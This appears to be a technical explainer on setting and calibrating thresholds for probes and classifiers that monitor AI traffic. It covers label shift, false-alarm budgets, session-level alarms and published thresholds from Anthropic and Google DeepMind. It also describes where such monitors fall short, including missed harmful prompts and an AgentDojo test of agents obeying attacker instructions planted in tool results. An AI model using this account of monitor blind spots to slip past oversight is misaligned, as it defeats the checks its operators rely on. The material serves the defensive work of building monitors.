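Unlabelled data cannot determine the class shares unless the class distributions are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted combination of the others (Lecestre, 2025, *Robust Label Shift Quantification*). If the hard negatives looked like a blend of ordinary negatives and positives, EM could not distinguish an increase in hard negatives from an increase in positives.

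### What unlabelled data can reveal

A reliability diagram on held-out training data can show a wrong slope. An operator checking whether positives or negatives have changed can start with the scores of unlabelled deployment cases.

*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) describes a test of the label shift assumption. The assumption is false if no mixture of the positive and negative score distributions from the labelled data fits the deployment scores to within sampling error. A simple version of the test is to calculate the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the base rate at several thresholds. If label shift holds, the estimates should agree and lie between 0 and 1.

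This check would reveal the change in the example where hard negatives fall from half of all negatives to 1%. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags 28.3% of the test negatives but only 7.2% of all deployment cases. The estimated base rate is −33% at that threshold and −7% at a threshold of 3. Sampling error could not plausibly produce values this far below zero if the test set contains thousands of cases.

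A simpler test, from Lipton and colleagues, checks whether a classifier's predictions have the same distribution in deployment as on labelled data. Under label shift, a difference means that the class shares have changed. But the test assumes label shift, so it cannot check for it. If a pneumonia detector suddenly flags 5% of patients instead of 0.1%, the cause might be an outbreak or a new X-ray machine.

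Deployment scores can pass the mixture test even when the assumption is false. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic is harmful requests and another 1% is crime fiction, which was absent from the test data and has the same score distribution as harmful requests. The deployment scores would fit a mixture perfectly, but the estimated base rate would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the activations also had the same distribution, no test on unlabelled activations could reveal the mistake. Such tests also can't detect concept shift, such as a change in the operator's definition of harmful.

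Changes in the scores of rare positives are also hard to detect. Suppose the scores of real positives follow N(2,1) instead of N(3,1). At a threshold of 2.33, the TPR falls from 75% to 37%, which removes about 380 flags per million cases at a base rate of 0.1%. The same threshold produces about 10,000 false alarms per million cases. If the developer measured the FPR on 1,000 negatives, the expected number of false alarms has a standard error of about 3,100, so the missing flags would go unnoticed.

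Some changes can be detected only with labelled deployment cases. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) proposes a test for operators who already have a candidate correction and receive a few labels over time. Because the test is anytime-valid, the operator can check the result after every label without increasing the risk of a false conclusion. The test can confirm that a correction is consistent with the labels so far, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

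The operator can check the corrected probabilities by labeling a random sample of flagged cases. If 100 flagged cases have an average corrected probability of 30%, about 30 should be positive. Finding only five would show that the probabilities are too high, though the cause could be a wrong base rate, inflated logits or harder negatives. The operator also has to label some unflagged cases to find positives that now score below the threshold.

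## How can a threshold be set without knowing the base rate?

An operator can set a threshold using only benign cases, by choosing a score that only a small, fixed share of them (the false-alarm budget) exceeds. This doesn't require estimating the base rate, and the extra log-odds from balanced training don't affect which cases the probe flags. But the operator learns nothing about how likely a flagged case is to be positive, and the budget holds only for benign traffic that resembles the cases used to set the threshold.

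### The false-alarm budget

In the running example, where negatives follow N(0,1) and positives N(3,1), 0.1% of negatives score above 3.09. A threshold at that score meets a false positive budget of 0.1% and catches 46% of positives. At that score, a balanced probe outputs 0.992 and a probe corrected to a base rate of 0.001 outputs 0.106. If the operator sets the threshold from each probe's outputs on benign cases, both probes flag the same cases, because the correction lowers every logit and the threshold by the same amount.

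*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which treats the base rate as unknown. The criterion caps the probability of a false alarm and maximises the probability of detection under that cap. The best rule flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, and a well-fitted probe trained on balanced data already ranks cases in that order.

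Precision still depends on the base rate. At a threshold of 3.09, precision is 82% if one case in 100 is positive, 32% if one in 1,000 is, and 4.4% if one in 10,000 is.

The choice of budget also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The likelihood ratio at 3.09 is 118, so at a base rate of 0.1% this threshold minimises expected loss only if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.01%, a miss would have to be about 85 times as bad. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can keep to a budget but can't tell whether it is the right one.

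### How many benign cases are needed?

Setting the threshold so that the intended share of held-out negatives scores above it gives a true false positive rate (FPR) higher than intended about half the time, because about half of all samples happen to contain too few high-scoring negatives. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 500 negatives each, aiming for an FPR of at most 5%. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the datasets.

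Their remedy is to leave a margin. Sort n held-out negatives by score, and flag a new case only if it scores above the k-th lowest. Let α be the budget and q the score that a share α of all negatives exceeds. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below q, which means that at least k of the n negatives scored below q. Each negative does so with probability 1−α, so

P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n,j) · (1−α)^j · α^(n−j)

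where the sum runs from j = k to n and C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The operator picks the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ, the accepted risk of breaking the budget.

The most cautious choice is k = n, which makes the highest held-out score the threshold. Only one term of the sum remains, (1−α)^n, the chance that every held-out negative scored below q. This is at most δ when

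n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α)

A 5% false positive budget requires at least 59 negatives for 95% confidence, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. A 1% budget requires 299, and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. With fewer negatives, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample does not meet the budget with 95% confidence.

An operator with only the minimum gets a much stricter threshold than the budget requires. For a 0.1% budget with 95% confidence, the running example gives:

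| Held-out negatives | Negatives allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 0.070% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 44% |

The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that negatives in deployment come from the same distribution as the held-out negatives. It also assumes that the held-out negatives are independent of each other and of the training data, so a hundred messages from one conversation do not count as a hundred negatives.

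### An audit of alarm thresholds

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used this bound to test probes on four tasks. For each task, Gao set thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% on one set of negatives, with 95% confidence, and then measured the error rates on separate test data. The results for the main probe on each task were:

| What the probe predicts | Negatives for calibration | FPR, 5% budget | TPR, 5% budget | FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
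|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| The model will refuse a request | 372 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The FPR is low on the first task because there are so few negatives. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold has to be the highest score among them, which gives an FPR of 1.4% on average. The last task has only 23 negatives, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so the alarm stays off. Gao does not count the absence of false alarms there as a success.

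The third task uses AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt sets off the alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. The false-alarm budget was 10%, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that used only the visible text reached 20.0%, as did one that combined the probe with the visible text. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the probe raising 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.2%. The two sets contained different tasks, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold under such a change.

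A second probe for the same task, which averages activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. AUROC compares individual attempts, but the threshold rule took the highest-scoring safe attempt from each of 100 cases and used the second-highest of those 100 scores, which very few unsafe attempts could exceed. With only 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%.

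On the refusal task, Gao also trained a monitor to rank well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### False alarms add up over a session

A probe that scores every message in a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each benign message sets off the alarm with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a message does not is 1−p, and the probability that none of n messages does is (1−p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

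1 − (1−p)^n

| FPR per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Messages in one conversation are not independent, since a benign conversation about explosives may score high throughout. Gao notes that without assuming independence, one can say only that the probability of at least one false alarm in a conversation lies between p and the smaller of np and 1, where p is the false alarm rate per message and n is the number of messages. It equals p if every conversation with a false alarm has one on every message, and np if no conversation has more than one.

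To keep the FPR for whole sessions at 1% over 50 independent messages, an operator needs an FPR of about 0.02% per message. In the running example, that raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.54 and lowers the TPR per message from 75% to 29%. But harmful sessions offer several chances of detection. With five harmful messages that score independently, the probe would catch 83% of such sessions even at the higher threshold.

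A better method is to take the highest score in each benign session and set the threshold on those maxima, which accounts for any dependence between messages. Alfano and colleagues also set the Iris Cyber Probe's thresholds on whole sessions. A 0.1% budget then requires at least 2,995 benign sessions, not messages. The operator has to repeat the procedure if sessions get longer, because a threshold that flags 1% of benign sessions with 20 independent messages would flag 9.6% of those with 200.

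### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic uses false-alarm budgets for classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Two systems with thresholds set this way refused a smaller share of production traffic, 0.073% and 0.038%. The final system, whose first stage is a linear probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial.

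That rate counts true and false alarms together, so it limits both. The FPR is at most about 0.05%, and flagged positives make up at most 0.05% of traffic. If the system catches at least half of all positives, the base rate is at most 0.1%. The rate alone doesn't determine precision, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule, which Google DeepMind chose for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The threshold is the one that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of harmful prompts missed, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts about cybersecurity. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so only the first two weights affected the threshold.

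These weights combine costs with base rates. The expected loss per case is

(1−π)·c_FP·FPR + π·c_FN·(1−TPR)

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Weights of 50 and 5 minimise this loss if (1−π)·c_FP is ten times π·c_FN. At a base rate of 0.1%, that makes a miss about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.01% it makes a miss 1,000 times as bad, and at 50% a false alarm would be ten times as bad as a miss. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by rarity and partly by their wish to almost never flag ordinary prompts. The rule therefore requires no explicit base rate, but anyone who reuses the weights also adopts an unstated combination of base rate and costs.

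If a false alarm is equally bad for both kinds of negative, the weights of 50 and 2 similarly imply that about one negative in 26 is hard.

In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table compares the two versions of the probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected:

| Test set | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, FPR | 0.7% | 0.21% |
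| Very long coding prompts, FPR | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short cybersecurity questions, FPR | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Longer cybersecurity conversations, FPR | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short harmful prompts, share missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |

The figures for longer conversations correspond to 7 and 1 out of 61, so they are imprecise. The weights also affected which of 100 training runs Kramár and colleagues kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. They raised the weight on misses because the earlier version missed too many harmful prompts. They had also tried hard limits on the FPR but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in a probe's FPR could push it over the limit.

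The differences between rows show why a budget must specify a population. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) give a stronger example in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They set a linear probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests containing alarming words as the language model refused. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model refused only 4% of them.

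Developers also change their budgets as the harm from a miss changes. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would block some benign uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's release.

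### Positives in the calibration traffic

Real traffic is the most realistic source of negatives, but unlabelled traffic also contains positives. Suppose 0.1% of it is positive and the operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all cases. If the probe separated the classes perfectly, every flagged case would be positive, so the true FPR would be zero and the threshold would be higher than necessary.

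In the running example, positives and negatives overlap, so the effect is smaller. With a budget of 0.1% of all calibration cases, the results are:

| Positives in the calibration traffic | Threshold | True FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 0.10% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 3.10 | 0.10% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 3.24 | 0.06% | 40% |
| 1% | 4.29 | 0.001% | 10% |

The problem becomes severe once positives outnumber the flags the budget allows. If 1% of traffic is positive and an operator flags only 0.1% of traffic, no probe can catch more than a tenth of the positives.

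Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contaminating the calibration set with positives lowers the FPR, as long as positives tend to score higher than negatives. They measured the effect on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%. When 5% of the calibration images were positives, the true FPR was 0.4%, and using a clean calibration set nearly doubled the detection rate. When 1% were positives, the true FPR was 0.8%, and using a clean set raised the detection rate by 17%.

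Discarding the highest-scoring cases is a poor remedy, because some of them are real negatives. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5% of scores from the set with 5% contamination, the FPR rose to 3.6%, well over the 1% target. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed positives kept the FPR at 0.8% and raised detection by 79% compared with no cleaning. Labelling 50 random cases instead and using only the negatives detected nothing, because so few cases are not enough to set a threshold for a 1% FPR.

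Their proof for this method requires the number of labels to be at most a share α of the calibration cases, so 50 labels and a 0.1% budget require about 50,000 cases. In their experiments, however, the method also kept to the target with more labels than the proof allows. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) compensates for mislabelled data differently, by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

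Some operators want to limit all flags, not only false ones, because their reviewers have time for a fixed number. Their calibration traffic can then include positives. But an operator who always flags the top 0.1% of recent traffic will raise the threshold whenever harmful requests become more common, and will miss a larger share of them.

### Decisions that still need probabilities

In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute decides which cases to send to a classifier that uses more. An operator can choose what share of cases to send based on compute alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the compute per case as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless cases sent on. They ignore harmful cases because these are a negligible part of real traffic. In Anthropic's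 final production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Deciding whether that share is worth its cost requires probabilities. If the second classifier made no mistakes, a case would be worth sending on whenever its probability of being positive exceeded the cost of the check divided by the cost of a miss. If this ratio is 1 in 1,000 and the base rate is 0.1%, the running example's threshold would be 1.50, and the probe would send on 6.8% of traffic. At a base rate of 0.01%, the threshold would rise to 2.27, and the probe would send on 1.2%.

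Staffing a review team raises a similar problem. The flag rate determines how many cases reviewers open, but real positives usually take longer to handle. Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes and a real case takes an hour. With a million cases a day and a threshold of 3.09, reviewers in the running example would need about 550 hours a day at a base rate of 0.1%, but only about 130 at 0.01%.

Combining monitors requires scores on a common scale. For cases sent to its second stage, Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's logit. A constant error in either logit, such as the one from balanced training, would shift every sum equally, so a threshold set on the sums would account for it. A wrong slope would change the monitors' relative weights, which moving the threshold could not correct. For example, if overfitting had doubled the probe's logits,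 the probe would have the same influence as a correctly scaled one with a weight of 1.10.

When two monitors provide independent evidence within each class, the operator can add their log likelihood ratios and then add the prior log-odds once. Correcting each monitor for the base rate before adding would count the prior twice, which would make the combined log-odds too low by 6.9 at a base rate of one in a thousand. If the operator instead flags any case that either monitor flags, false alarms accumulate across monitors as they do over messages, so two monitors that each have an FPR of 0.1% can have a combined FPR of up to 0.2%.

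Calibrated probabilities or a labelled sample are also needed to report how common harmful requests are, because when they are very rare, the flag rate barely changes with their frequency. With a threshold of 3.09 in the running example, the probe flags 0.100% of traffic if none of it is harmful and 0.105% if one request in ten thousand is.
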